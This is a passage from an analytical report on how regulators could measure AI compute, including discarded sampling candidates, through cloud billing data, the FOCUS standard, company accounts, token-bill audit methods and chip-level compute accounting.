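All of these units can also measure work a company does for itself, which invoices don't cover. OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes problem involved about 10,000 agents for 88 hours, or about 880,000 agent-hours if they all ran the whole time. An agent-hour is not a unit of compute, because an agent may spend much of its time waiting for a program to finish, and one chip can serve many agents at once.

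A rough illustration is still possible. Suppose each agent wrote 50 tokens per second without a break, using the imaginary 100-billion-parameter model:

- Text written: 880,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 50 tokens = 1.6e11 tokens.
- Compute: 1.6e11 tokens × 2e11 FLOP = 3.2e22 FLOP.
- Chip time at 40% of peak: about 22,000 H100 chip-hours, or 250 chips for 88 hours.

OpenAI's real figures could be many times higher or lower, since its model may be much larger and the agents also had to read a lot of text. In this illustration, the whole effort uses compute equal to about 0.3% of the EU's training threshold. At the Astra output price of $40 per million tokens, a customer would have paid about $6.3 million for the same text.

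But there was no sale, so there was no invoice. A law requiring companies to charge for every candidate, or to list discarded tokens on each bill, would have no effect on a project that nobody was billed for. OpenAI might charge its own research department for computing, but outsiders would see that internal record only if OpenAI chose or was obliged to show it to them.

It is also hard to say which part of the work was discarded. An agent that followed a false lead may have saved the others from trying it, and so contributed to the result even if none of its text appears in the proof. Counting everything the agents generated avoids having to decide which text was discarded.

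Existing duties would require companies to report little of this. Signatories to the EU code complete a documentation form when they put a model on the market, so a model used only inside the company may not have one. Even if it did, the benchmark on the form would not cover the project. California's SB 53 comes closer, because it requires large developers to send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, but it does not require them to state how much compute that use involved. If OpenAI later trained a model on the agents' work, some of the compute used to produce that work could count towards the EU's training threshold, but only because the text had become training data.

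A reporting duty could cover internal projects if it applied to all work done on a company's chips, whether or not anyone paid for the output. The company would then report the 22,000 chip-hours in the illustration just as it would report chip-hours spent on customers. If it had rented the chips, there would also be a bill from the cloud company that owned the data centre.

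## What cloud companies' usage records show

The third step of the argument is that someone infers compute from charges. The main proposal for doing so relies on the bills a cloud company sends a developer for chip time, not the bills the developer sends its customers for answers. In the sixteen-candidate example, the chips take eleven times as long to produce all the candidates as to produce one, and a developer that rents the chips pays for all of that time.

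### The proposal

The most advanced models need tens of thousands of specialised chips, and few companies can supply that many. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) therefore proposes that governments regulate AI developers partly through cloud companies, much as they use banks to detect money laundering. A cloud company would secure the models on its machines, keep records of large customers' use, check those records against what the customers declare, and cut off customers that break the rules.

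Suppose a developer tells its cloud company that it is training several small models, none large enough to report. The cloud company would compare that claim with the hardware and hours the developer used, and flag any mismatch for investigation.

Heim and colleagues don't count services that sell access to ready-made models as compute providers, though they add that similar measures could help if governments wanted to regulate those services. The third step of the argument doesn't apply to their method, which never uses the invoice for 3,000 tokens, but it does apply to people who can't see the cloud company's records, such as the buyer of training data who has only a supplier's invoice.

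In the United States, the scheme is still a proposal. Heim and colleagues based their case study on the now-revoked Executive Order 14110, which also required cloud companies to report foreign customers that trained very large models. In Europe, Erben and colleagues also suggest that cloud companies could verify training compute without seeing proprietary information.

### Which data exist and who can falsify them

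Heim and colleagues wanted to find out what cloud companies already record, so they conducted six interviews with cloud companies between October 2023 and February 2024 and read the privacy policies of large and small providers. The table summarises their findings.

| Type of data | Examples | Do cloud companies already collect it? | Can a customer falsify it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer information | Name, billing address, IP address | Yes | Much of it |
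| Billing data | Hardware configuration, hours of use | Yes | Very difficult or impossible |
| Data on the whole cluster | Power use, network traffic between machines | Yes | Can disguise the work, probably at a cost in performance |
| Data on each machine | Chip utilisation, memory traffic | Some do | Can disguise the work, probably at a cost in performance |
| Contents of the work | Code, data, training settings | No | Unclear, as it depends on the method of checking |

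The billing data are the hardest to falsify because the cloud company assigns the machines and times their use itself, so a customer can't shorten the hours on its bill. But the customer may be able to hide its identity, for instance by opening accounts in several names, which would leave the regulator with accurate hours attached to the wrong companies.

Power and network data are easier to manipulate, because a customer can change how its software runs so that one kind of work resembles another. Heim and colleagues expect this to waste computing power, which could make the disguise too expensive for a job that already costs tens of millions of dollars. Chip utilisation is difficult to collect when the customer rents a "bare metal" machine, on which it controls all the software.

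Cloud companies usually cannot inspect customers' code and data, by design. Some newer chips have a protected area that could let a customer prove a single fact about its work without revealing anything else, but in 2024 nobody had fully tested this for large AI jobs. A count of discarded candidates would need this kind of proof, because only the developer's own software distinguishes an answer it returned from one it deleted.

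### What chip-hours can prove

For their simplest estimate, Heim and colleagues apply the hardware-based formula to all the chips a customer could use and assume a level of utilisation. They call the result a theoretical compute budget. A more precise version replaces the assumed utilisation with measurements from the chips.

For example, if a model provider rents 1,000 H100 chips for 30 days, the cloud company bills it for 720,000 chip-hours. At 40% of peak speed, the chips perform about 1.0e24 FLOP. That is enough for any one of these:

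- 157 million requests like the one in the example, with sixteen candidates each.
- 1.7 billion such requests with one candidate each.
- Training the 100-billion-parameter model on 1.7 trillion tokens.

The bill is the same in all three cases. In the first case, it includes the time spent on 2.4 billion discarded answers, but nothing on it shows that those answers existed.

The total still puts an upper limit on any one activity, since no single job can use more compute than the customer used overall. For a strict limit, the regulator should assume that the chips ran at full speed, because a skilled team might exceed 40% of that. The limit for the 1,000 chips is then 2.6e24 FLOP, or 5.2e24 if they used 8-bit numbers throughout. Even the higher figure is below the EU's threshold of 1e25, so the customer can't have crossed it with these chips in that month. Regulators can use this calculation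 to clear small customers, but it is a poor way to find out what large ones did.

Heim and colleagues would reduce this limitation by using patterns in power use and network traffic to tell training from inference. This would not separate discarded candidates from returned ones, because the chips do the same work for both. It could also mislead a regulator when a developer generates its own training data. In the earlier example of a model on either side of the EU threshold, the developer used 8e24 FLOP to generate synthetic text and 9e24 to train on the full dataset. The chips run inference to generate the text, but the European Commission counts that work as training compute. A cloud company that reported only the work that looked like training would report 9e24, just under the threshold, when the legal total was 1.7e25.

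### The FOCUS billing standard

A regulator that wanted chip-hours from several cloud companies would need them in a common format, and the industry has one for billing. FOCUS, an open specification supported by the FinOps Foundation, gives different sellers' billing data the same columns so that a customer can combine them. *FOCUS Specification 1.4* (2026) describes uses such as budgeting and dividing costs among departments, but does not list regulating AI as a use.

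The most relevant column records the quantity a customer consumed. The FinOps Foundation's *Consumed Quantity* defines it as the volume of a metered item, so the column omits work that the seller doesn't meter. For a rented machine, the unit can be hours. In an example from Microsoft, a customer has committed to pay for 24 hours of a two-core machine but runs an eight-core machine, which uses up the commitment four times as fast, in six hours. The consumed quantity is 6, but a separate column for the commitment shows 24, so an auditor who read the commitment column by mistake would overstate the hours by a factor of four.

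FOCUS also has a column that distinguishes used from unused reserved capacity. Excluding the unused capacity could lower the upper limit on a customer's compute, although a machine can be switched on and still do nothing.

For AI services, the consumed quantity may be a number of tokens. The FinOps Foundation's *FOCUS for AI* calls tokens, API calls and outcomes "abstracted meters not tied to hardware", and notes that they depend on the seller to report what the customer used. Depending on what the seller charges for, a record that follows the same standard can therefore list chip-hours that include the computing spent on discarded candidates, or tokens that leave those candidates out.

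The FinOps Foundation's *FOCUS Specification v1.0* (2024) requires the costs in the data to add up to the customer's invoices for the period. This rule checks charges, so if fifteen discarded answers add nothing to the price, the data can leave them out and still match the invoices.

Version 1.5 of FOCUS was due for ratification on 3 December 2026. According to the FinOps Foundation's *What's coming in FOCUS 1.5, and what is not*, it lets sellers name the model behind a charge and label tokens as input or output and as cached or uncached. An auditor who knew the model's size could then use the right number of FLOP per token. But the new labels are only recommended, and none of them distinguishes returned output from discarded output.

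Some AI cloud companies already use the standard. Nebius, for example, exports usage data that follow version 1.2, with three deviations that all concern discounts. A regulator could ask for the files customers already receive, and would mainly have to decide which companies must send them.

### Renting, owning and reselling

Who has a chip-hour record depends on who owns the chips and who runs the model.

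Anthropic's S-1, the document a company files with the American securities regulator before it first sells shares to the public, shows that Anthropic rents most of its computing. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the main suppliers are Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and that Anthropic has also agreed to rent chips from SpaceX. Anthropic uses its own software to assign work to each cloud. Each supplier can record the hours on its own chips, and Anthropic's customers see tokens, but only Anthropic can easily see its usage across all the suppliers. An outsider who collected all the suppliers' records would still have to convert the hours separately for Amazon's, Google's, Nvidia's and AMD's chips, because their speeds differ.

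Some model providers have their own data centres. Google builds them for its own AI products, and Meta mostly uses its computing internally. Such a company needs detailed records to run its machines, but no supplier bills it for chip-hours, so no other company holds a copy. Heim and colleagues would apply the same duties to internal use, so that a developer couldn't escape them by not calling itself a customer.

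Anthropic is moving towards an arrangement between these two. According to Forlini, its partners will provide the land, power and buildings for a group of new data centres and manage them, while Anthropic leases the computing. The rent is $125.2 billion over five years, before interest. If the rent is fixed, the lease would show how much capacity Anthropic had but not how much it used, though the partners could still measure the electricity.

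A software company may resell another company's model by buying tokens from the provider and selling finished answers. If the reseller requests sixteen candidates and passes on the best, it normally pays for all sixteen, so its purchase records include the discarded ones even though its customers' invoices don't. If the model provider generates the extra candidates at its own expense, the reseller receives only one answer. Only the company that owns the chips, or the one that runs the model on them, then has a record of the other candidates.

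FOCUS helps here because it has one column for the company that provides a service and another for the company whose infrastructure the service runs on. A reseller's billing data can therefore show an auditor where to look for chip-hours, even though the data don't include them.

Sometimes the reseller is a cloud company that runs another developer's model on its own chips. It then knows both how many chip-hours the model used and how many tokens it sold, and could notice if the chip-hours were far too high for that many tokens. This makes it better placed than any other outsider to detect discarded work.

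| Arrangement | Who holds a chip-hour record | Who sees only tokens or outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider rents chips | Each cloud company, for its own chips | The provider's customers |
| Model provider owns its data centres | The provider alone | The provider's customers |
| Software company resells a model | The owner of the chips, and perhaps the model provider | The reseller and its customers |
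| Cloud company resells a model on its own chips | The cloud company | The cloud company's customers |

### Objections to relying on cloud companies

Heim and colleagues acknowledge that a cloud company and a developer may both profit from false reports, especially if they are partners or the same firm. This concern applies to Anthropic's suppliers. Forlini notes that Amazon, Google and Microsoft have all invested in Anthropic, buy its products and compete with it. Heim and colleagues suggest protecting whistleblowers, inspecting data centres, licensing cloud companies and limiting the partnerships that most encourage collusion.

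A cloud company also has a commercial reason to keep accurate records, because it wants payment for every hour it sells. To deceive the regulator, it would have to report figures that disagreed with its own invoices, and an inspector could catch this by comparing the report with what the developer paid. This safeguard is absent when a developer owns its chips, so the case for inspections is strongest there.

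Developers might also split their work among several clouds so that no supplier sees enough to report. Heim and colleagues reply that few companies can supply this much computing, and that each new generation of models usually needs about ten times as much compute as the last. If the threshold is slightly above today's models, a developer would have to divide the next one among more than ten suppliers. They also want cloud companies to record how fast each customer can compute, as well as the total compute used, which could expose someone who trains part of a model on one cloud and then moves to the next.

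This reply is weaker for discarded samples than for training. The chips in a training run have to exchange data constantly, which makes the run hard to spread over distant sites, whereas each candidate is independent and can be generated anywhere. The developer in the synthetic-text example would need only two suppliers, one for generating the text and one for training, to keep both records below 1e25, even if both suppliers reported accurately. Adding the two figures together would solve this. The regulator could do it, or the cloud companies could do it through a secure exchange, which Heim and colleagues also propose.

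Data centres abroad are harder to oversee. A country that acts alone may drive developers and cloud companies to places with fewer rules, and a foreign government may forbid a company to hand over records stored on its territory. Heim and colleagues propose common international standards and a stronger measure, a "club" whose members get advanced chips only if they accept oversight. They concede that this could hurt the American chip industry and would work only while the United States and its allies lead in making such chips. A developer could also answer customers at home and generate its training data overseas. A partial record of discarded candidates could then be worse than none if a regulator mistook the domestic total for the full total.

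Customers may object that the records expose their business. Nobody can tell from the hours and hardware used what text a model wrote, and Heim and colleagues would confine the scheme to the few customers that use enormous amounts of compute. They also suggest that a cloud company could report only when it has reasonable grounds to suspect a violation. Commercial secrecy is harder to protect, since a supplier that competes with its customer can learn from the hours how much the customer is growing. According to Forlini, Anthropic warns investors of this risk in its S-1. But the supplier already has the hours because it bills for them, so it would learn nothing new by passing a total to a regulator.

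### Company accounts as a check from above

Where chip-hour records are unavailable, a company's total spending on computing could set an upper limit on how much work it has left out. Anthropic's filing gives unusually direct figures. Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that the company spent $2.4 billion serving tokens to customers in the first half of 2026, and another $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for research and the development of new models.

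These figures suggest that customers' bills are a poor guide to Anthropic's compute, even without counting discarded outputs. About four-fifths of the $12.1 billion went on work that no customer ordered, so an auditor who reconstructed every token behind every invoice, including the rejected ones, would still miss most of the spending.

The accounts can also help lower the upper limit on compute that a buyer of training data calculates from the price it paid. At the earlier rate of 2.6e18 FLOP per dollar, a trillion tokens bought for $5 million could represent at most 1.3e25 FLOP. If the supplier's model has 200 billion active parameters, that allows up to 32 candidates for each one delivered. Anthropic's revenue for the half-year was $16.28 billion, and it spent about 15 cents of each dollar on serving customers. For a supplier with the same ratio, the limit would fall to about 1.9e24 FLOP,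 or fewer than five candidates. The ratio is a company-wide average, and a single contract for heavily filtered data could have a very different one.

Kahn's and Forlini's figures come from the same filing but probably cover different categories of spending. Forlini reports that Anthropic's compute cost $5.6 billion in the second quarter. Subtracting this from Kahn's total for the half-year leaves $6.5 billion for the first quarter, so if the categories were the same, spending would have fallen while revenue more than doubled. "Infrastructure" may, for instance, include more than compute. A regulator would have to settle such questions of definition before treating either number as a limit.

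Converting dollars into FLOP adds more uncertainty because suppliers give large customers discounts and chips differ in cost per operation. A company that owns its chips also usually spreads their cost over several years. If it bought $30 billion of chips and wrote them off evenly over five years, its accounts would show $6 billion a year whether the chips were busy or idle. An auditor might therefore be able to detect from the accounts a provider that generated sixteen candidates for every answer, but probably not one that generated two.

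Financial audits don't remove these problems, because auditors check whether the company recorded its costs properly, not how many operations it bought. Half-year figures in an S-1 are often unaudited. Accounts also don't always separate computing from other costs. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* describes OpenAI's audited accounts for 2025, in which close to half of $34 billion in costs went to Microsoft, its largest supplier of computing. Microsoft's share is at best a rough guide to OpenAI's compute spending, since the payments may cover other things and OpenAI may use other suppliers. OpenAI had not filed those accounts with the securities regulator, and they became public only because the writer Ed Zitron obtained them.

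## Audits of token bills

Several research groups have built tools to check whether a provider billed for more tokens than its model generated, which is the error customers worry about. A compute regulator worries about the opposite error, that the model generated more tokens than the records show. In the sixteen-candidate example, the model processed all 3,000 tokens on the bill, so the customer has no reason to complain. The bill omits the other 30,000 tokens, and none of the tools is designed to find them.

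Customers have some reason to worry about their token bills. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Invisible Tokens, Visible Bills*, tested four OpenAI reasoning models and found 25 to 46 hidden reasoning tokens for each answer token. *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways* (2026) tested ten commercial gateways, which resell many companies' models through one interface, and found cases of inaccurate billing and model substitution.

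Sun and colleagues define the fault as a reported quantity above the actual one, whether the provider inflates the number of tokens or the number of model calls. If the provider runs the model it advertised and tool calls are left aside, its improper gain is:

(reported tokens − actual tokens) × price per token

For the sixteen-candidate request, the provider reports 2,000 output tokens, but the model wrote 32,000. At Astra rates, the gain is −$1.20, so by this measure the provider is undercharging.

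### Committing to hidden tokens

CoIn, short for "Counting the Invisible", checks hidden reasoning without revealing most of it. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *CoIn*, designed it for a provider that cooperates and an auditor that both sides trust. It works as follows:

1. The provider divides the hidden reasoning into blocks, for example of 256 tokens.
2. It computes a fingerprint for each token from two embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent meaning. One embedding describes the token and the other describes its block. The auditor chooses the embedding model.
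3. The provider puts each fingerprint through a hash function, which produces a short code that changes if the data change. It hashes these codes in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, until one code is left. Once the auditor has this final code, the provider can't change the tokens unnoticed.
4. The auditor samples tokens, by default from 30% of the blocks at first. For each one, the provider supplies the fingerprint and the other codes needed to recompute the final code. If the result doesn't match, the provider has changed something.
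5. Two small neural networks judge whether the sampled tokens fit their block and whether the block is relevant to the answer. If the result is poor, the auditor samples another block, and it flags the bill if no check has passed when the blocks run out.

The last step guards against a provider adding filler before it computes the codes, since the count would still match. To test the system, Sun and colleagues inserted fake tokens into five sets of reasoning by DeepSeek-R1, two on mathematics and one each on medicine, programming and general questions. With three fake tokens for every real one, CoIn detected up to 94.7% of cases on average. When only 10% of the tokens were forged, the detection rate was 40.1%, although a provider gains much less from inflation that small.

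Suppose that 1,800 of the 2,000 tokens in each of the sixteen candidates are hidden reasoning. The provider commits only to the 1,800 behind the returned answer. The count is right and the text is relevant, so the bill passes. The codes prove that the provider didn't alter the tokens it committed to, but not that it committed to all the tokens it generated.

Committing to all sixteen candidates might even cause a false alarm. Sun and colleagues trained the relevance check to reject text that doesn't support the answer, including reasoning copied from other problems, so a candidate that reached a different answer could easily look like padding. Even without fake text, the check misjudged about 12% of genuine blocks, partly because some real reasoning contributes little to the final answer. A compute auditor would have to drop the relevance check, since irrelevant text takes as much computing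 as relevant text.

### Estimating the hidden length

*Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) presents PALACE, which uses small language models trained to predict the number of reasoning tokens from a prompt and its answer. It needs no access to the hidden tokens of the request under audit. A classifier first identifies the subject so that PALACE can use a version of the model adapted to it. The auditor then flags a bill that is too far from the prediction.

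The table gives the results for a model with 3 billion parameters.

| Subject | Predictions within 33% of the true length | Average error per request | Error in the total for all requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| General questions | 87% | 18% | 6% |
| Mathematics | 62% | 31% | 7% |
| Programming | 60% | 35% | 6% |
| Medicine | 59% | 34% | 14% |

Errors in opposite directions partly cancel, so PALACE is better at checking a month of requests than a single one. But a low error in the total isn't strong evidence that a method uses the content of the requests. A much simpler network, given only the lengths of the prompt and answer, had an error of about 1% to 2% in the total, though its average error per request was between 26% and 87%. Wang and colleagues conclude that this network had memorised the overall pattern of each dataset.

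With an error of 31%, PALACE would predict between about 1,240 and 2,360 hidden tokens for the returned candidate. The provider reports 1,800, so the bill passes again. PALACE learned to predict the length of one line of reasoning, and the provider reported that length accurately.

In principle, a regulator could adapt this method. If the training data gave the total tokens written for all the candidates, the model would learn to predict about 32,000 where the provider reported 2,000. An error of 35% is small compared with a sixteenfold gap. But PALACE relies on sample data from the provider, and the provider could supply figures for single candidates only. The method would also be less accurate if the provider varied the number of candidates for reasons that can't be inferred from the prompt or the answer.

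### Checking the visible text

Customers who can read the whole output may still not know how many tokens it contains, because a model can split the same text in several ways. Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?*, give the example of "Damascus", which a model might write as two tokens while the provider claims four.

Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez (2025), in *Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models*, developed a statistical test for this. The auditor needs access to the model's token probabilities, from which it estimates how many tokens the model would use on average for a given text. It subtracts this estimate from the reported number to get a difference *E*ᵢ for each output, and updates a running score that starts at 1:

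*M*ᵢ = *M*ᵢ₋₁ × (1 + λ*E*ᵢ)

The weight λ controls how strongly each output affects the score. If the provider is honest, the differences average zero and the score does not tend to grow. The auditor flags the provider when the score passes 20, which keeps the chance of flagging an honest provider below 5%. In experiments with small open models, the test detected dishonest providers within about 70 outputs. For one of the models, λ was 0.07, so two extra tokens per output would multiply the score by an average of 1.14 with each output. Without random variation, the score would pass 20 after 23 outputs.

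If a provider reported two tokens too few each time, each report would multiply the score by 0.86, and the score would shrink towards zero. The test treats only overstatement as misconduct. Reversing the sign of *E*ᵢ would make it detect understatement, but only of the number of tokens in the returned text. In the sixteen-candidate example, the provider reports that number correctly, so the differences average zero with either sign.

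A provider can also overcharge by secretly making its model write more than necessary. To detect this, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The More It Says, the More You Pay*, sent each of 20 questions twice, once with an added instruction that encourages a longer answer. The instruction normally makes the answer much longer, but it has much less effect if the provider is already lengthening the model's answers. On four open models, the average detection rate was 85.1%, and the average false alarm rate was below 2%.

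Chen and colleagues then tested 15 third-party services and flagged seven. This is weak evidence of misconduct. The audit flagged any service that scored at least three points out of six, and six of the seven scored exactly three. Chen and colleagues had also set the thresholds using open models, while the services advertised GPT models whose real configuration outsiders couldn't check. They accept that the results don't prove deliberate misconduct by any service.

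This audit assumes that the customer can see every billed token and that the provider counts them correctly. Both assumptions hold for the visible part of the sixteen-candidate bill. The auditor compares the lengths of two returned answers, and the fifteen discarded candidates don't affect either length.

### Proofs tied to the computation

In *Token Inflation* (2026), Hoque, Zhang and colleagues examined CoIn, PALACE and the statistical test, and concluded that an audit can't guarantee correct counts if its evidence comes from the provider. They call for evidence outside the provider's control, such as cryptographic proofs or reports from secure hardware.

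*IMMACULATE* (2026) audits providers through verifiable computation, in which a provider proves that it ran a calculation correctly without revealing its model. The auditor checks only a sample of requests to limit the overhead. Tokenprov, the system in *Where Did My Tokens Go?* (2026), ties the agreed service, the model's execution, the measured usage and the charge to a single use of the service, so a provider can't attach a large bill to a small job.

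For the sixteen-candidate request, the provider could correctly prove that the returned answer came from the agreed model, took 3,000 tokens and cost 8.8 cents. If the agreed service was to generate sixteen candidates and return the best, a full proof would have to cover all sixteen. If the customer had agreed to buy only a single run of the model, the other fifteen runs would be separate work that nobody paid for, and the provider would have nothing to prove about them.

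In the second case, the customer wants the same evidence as the regulator. A provider that advertises the best of sixteen candidates could save money by generating only one, and the customer would need proof that it generated all sixteen to rule this out. But a provider that never advertises the number of candidates gives its customers no reason to ask for this proof.

### What the provider would have to log

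Sun and colleagues' *Invisible Tokens, Visible Bills* proposes a three-layer framework, which shows where the discarded candidates would be missing from the record.

- **Execution:** the provider does all the work for a request, including model calls, messages between agents and the use of tools.
- **Commitment and recording:** the provider turns that work into records that it can't later change unnoticed, such as hashed reasoning and encrypted call logs. If several agents took part, their records can go into a shared ledger.
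- **Auditing:** an outside auditor checks the records with whatever methods suit the service, and reports the result to the customer.

All sixteen candidates exist in the first layer. If the provider records only the one it bills for, the other fifteen are missing from the second layer, and the auditor in the third can't recover them. A record of every model call would help but wouldn't always be enough, because one call can generate several candidates, as with OpenAI's older *n* setting.

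The timing matters too. In the framework, the provider makes its commitments when the task is complete, and by then it knows which candidate it has chosen. It would be safer to open an entry for each candidate before generation starts and to close it whether or not the candidate is returned. For the example, the log would need at least these entries:

| Entry | Value in the example |
|---|---|
| Request number, shared by all candidates | One |
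| Model and active parameters | 100 billion |
| Prompt tokens read | 1,000 |
| Candidates started | 16 |
| Tokens written for each, even if stopped early | 2,000 |
| Tokens read by an 8-billion-parameter scorer | 48,000 |
| Result | 1 returned, 15 discarded |
| Chip time for generation | 16.5 chip-seconds |

The provider could commit to hashes of the candidates and show the auditor only the numbers, which would keep the text private. Numbering the candidates in advance would expose some omissions, since an auditor who saw candidate 7 of 16 could ask about the rest. But the provider could generate the other fifteen in a separate, unlogged job and record the returned answer as candidate 1 of 1. An auditor would have to compare the log with the total computation the chips performed to catch this.

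### How payment affects the number of candidates

A provider that charges per token can earn more by overstating its token count or by actually generating more tokens. Artola Velasco, Rontogiannis and colleagues (2026) modelled the second incentive in *Test-Time Compute Games*. In one simulation, nine providers competed to answer school mathematics problems with small Llama and Qwen models. Each used Best-of-*N* sampling with 1 to 64 candidates per problem. Customers paid for all the candidates, at prices 25% above cost, and mostly chose the provider whose accuracy was worth the most to them after subtracting the price.

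Each extra candidate added to the leading provider's profit, so the provider had a reason to keep generating more until customers were close to preferring a rival. The market settled at 16 candidates. The combined benefit to customers and providers was 16% lower than it could have been, because the last few candidates cost more than the added accuracy was worth.

Artola Velasco and colleagues compared this with an auction in which the provider's payment doesn't depend on its own compute. Each provider offers a quality and a price, and the best offer wins. The customer then pays:

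value of the winner's answers − net benefit offered by the runner-up

In the simulation, the winner's answers were worth $0.00742 per problem and the runner-up offered a net benefit of $0.0071. The customer paid the difference, $0.00032, compared with about $0.0012 in the ordinary market. The winner can't raise its payment by using more compute unless its answers improve, so it adds candidates only while the extra accuracy is worth more than the extra cost. Here it stopped at two.

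These numbers depend on assumed prices and on a value of $0.008 for each percentage point of accuracy, so they don't predict how many candidates a real company generates. But they suggest that the payment method affects both how many candidates a provider discards and how visible they are. In the ordinary market, the provider discarded fifteen candidates and billed for all of them. In the auction, it discarded one, and the payment didn't depend on how many it had generated. Auction pricing gives providers less reason to generate extra candidates, but it also makes any extras harder to see from the payment.

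A fixed price per output has a similar effect. The image company in the earlier example bears the cost of every extra attempt, so it makes them only if better images bring in enough new sales. It also has no reason to overstate the number of attempts, because the price doesn't depend on it.

One remedy for overbilling is to charge by the character. In *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?*, Artola Velasco and colleagues prove that only a price proportional to the number of characters removes a provider's incentive to misreport how it split a text into tokens. "Damascus" then costs the same whether the provider reports two tokens or four. At four characters per token, the Astra output rate would become $10 per million characters, and the 8,000-character answer in the example would still cost 8 cents. The customer could check this charge by counting characters, but an auditor would learn even less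 about the compute from the bill, which would no longer need a token count.

Legal thresholds give companies a reason to understate their compute. The developer in the synthetic-data example avoids the EU's duties for systemic-risk models if it leaves its discarded samples out of the count. A supplier of training data may not face a threshold itself, but a low figure could help it sell to a developer that does.

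When a supplier charges per token, these incentives conflict, and an auditor can use that conflict. Suppose the supplier bills a developer for ten trillion tokens but later tells a regulator that it generated only one trillion for that customer. The regulator can compare the two figures and ask which is false. If the supplier instead charges a fixed price for the selected tokens, its invoice can also list one trillion, matching the figure it gave the regulator.

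## Checking declared work against total chip use

An auditor can also compare the total computing that a data centre's chips perform in a month with the uses declared by the company that operates them. If the declared uses add up to much less than the total, the declaration is incomplete. Researchers call this comparison compute accounting. Unlike an audit of token bills, it can reveal work that doesn't appear on any bill.

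Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) give the most detailed plan for checking declared work against total chip use in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*. They wrote it for agreements between rival states about the use of thousands of chips for months. An auditor would have to establish that declared work happened as declared and followed the rules, that known data centres did no large amount of undeclared work, and that there were no hidden data centres. A provider that declared only the answers it returned would describe those answers accurately but fail the test for undeclared work, because its declaration would leave out most of what its chips did.

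### An unexplained remainder

Suppose a provider runs 10,000 chips for 30 days. Each has a peak speed of 1e15 FLOP per second and achieves 40% of it. The hardware-based formula gives:

10,000 × 2,592,000 seconds × 1e15 × 0.4 ≈ 1.04e25 FLOP

Suppose also that all of this compute goes to requests like the sixteen-candidate one in the earlier example, each using 6.6e15 FLOP. The chips then handle about 1.57 billion requests, writing 25 billion candidates and discarding 23.6 billion.

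The provider then declares its work on the basis of returned answers. At 3,000 tokens or 6e14 FLOP per request, the declared total is 9.4e23 FLOP, which is 11 times too low. If *C* is the compute the chips performed and *D* is the declared compute, the remainder is:

*R* = *C* − *D* = 1.04e25 − 9.4e23 ≈ 9.4e24 FLOP

The auditor's total therefore includes the compute used for discarded candidates, but nothing identifies it as such. The same 9.4e24 FLOP could have trained a 100-billion-parameter model on 15.7 trillion tokens, slightly more than the training run in the earlier example of a model near the EU threshold. An auditor who knows only *C* and *D* can't tell whether the compute went to discarded candidates or to a training run.

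Declaring every candidate would remove this remainder, but a real provider would probably still have a smaller one. If the provider also used the 8-billion-parameter scorer, scoring would take about 10% of the chips' total compute. A log that listed all the candidates but not the scorer's work would leave about 1.1e24 FLOP unexplained.

### How utilisation blurs the total

The auditor can know the number of chips, the hours and the peak speed fairly precisely, but utilisation is much less certain. Baker and colleagues report that it ranges from below 1% to around 90%, depending on the type of work, hardware and software. It is often low when a model generates text.

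In the example, the auditor can observe 7.2 million chip-hours and 1.57 billion returned answers. Every row of this table fits those two facts.

| Actual utilisation | Total compute | Remainder after counting returned answers | Candidates per request that would explain it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6% | 9.4e23 FLOP | None | 1 |
| 10% | 2.6e24 FLOP | 1.6e24 FLOP | 3.6 |
| 20% | 5.2e24 FLOP | 4.2e24 FLOP | 7.8 |
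| 40% | 1.04e25 FLOP | 9.4e24 FLOP | 16 |
| 60% | 1.56e25 FLOP | 1.46e25 FLOP | 24 |

So a provider that used its chips very inefficiently could have generated one candidate per request and discarded nothing. An auditor who could narrow utilisation to between 30% and 50% would rule this out, since the number of candidates would then have to be between about 12 and 20. The same range would not expose a provider that generated two candidates, because one candidate at 30% utilisation takes exactly as much chip time as two at 50%.

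### Tools for the auditor

Several tools could supply the figures for this comparison. Most exist in some form, but an auditor could not rely on the current versions if a company were determined to cheat.

| Tool | What it measures | Status in late 2026 | Does it show discarded candidates? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power and current sensors | Electricity used by a site, a rack or a chip | Ordinary meters exist; researchers are testing detailed monitoring on single chips | Only as part of the total |
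| Telemetry classifiers | Whether a chip's own readings look like training | Tested on nine types of chip | No, because they look like other inference |
| Network taps | Data moving between machines or in and out of a data centre | Commercial taps exist; versions secure enough for rival states are only proposed | Only if the candidates pass a tap |
| On-chip records | Which model and data a chip ran | Limited versions exist; complete and secure records are only proposed | Yes, if every run leaves a record |
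| Re-execution | Whether a logged job gives the declared result | Tested in research; secure facilities for it are only proposed | Only if the log includes them |

### Chip-hours, power and patterns of use

Baker and colleagues describe three ways to do the accounting. The simplest is to count the hours the chips were active, for instance with electricity meters on the servers, and convert the declared work into chip-hours. At 40% utilisation, the returned answers account for about 650,000 of the 7.2 million hours.

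The auditor has to assume a high utilisation for this conversion, because otherwise an unusually efficient company could do extra work in the hours it saved. But if an honest company's true utilisation was 20% and the auditor assumed 40%, even a perfect log would account for only half its hours. Baker and colleagues suggest estimating the best utilisation that similar systems achieve in practice, and giving companies technical help to reach it.

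An auditor could also measure energy use and multiply it by the number of operations per joule. If each chip in the example draws 700 watts, the chips use about 5,000 megawatt-hours in the month, or 1.8e13 joules. The auditor would get the right total by assuming 5.7e11 FLOP per joule. However, that rate changes with the number format, the chip's voltage and where the data are stored, and a power meter shows none of these.

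The energy method also counts duplicated operations, such as recomputing activations during training. Baker and colleagues propose limiting how far the operations the hardware performs can exceed those the model requires. For inference the two are normally equal, so a provider couldn't explain an elevenfold gap as recomputation. Discarded candidates belong in the declared work because each is a separate run of the model, not a repeated step within one run.

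Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, worked out how much undeclared computing a trusted power meter could miss. They divide the energy a machine uses into three parts:

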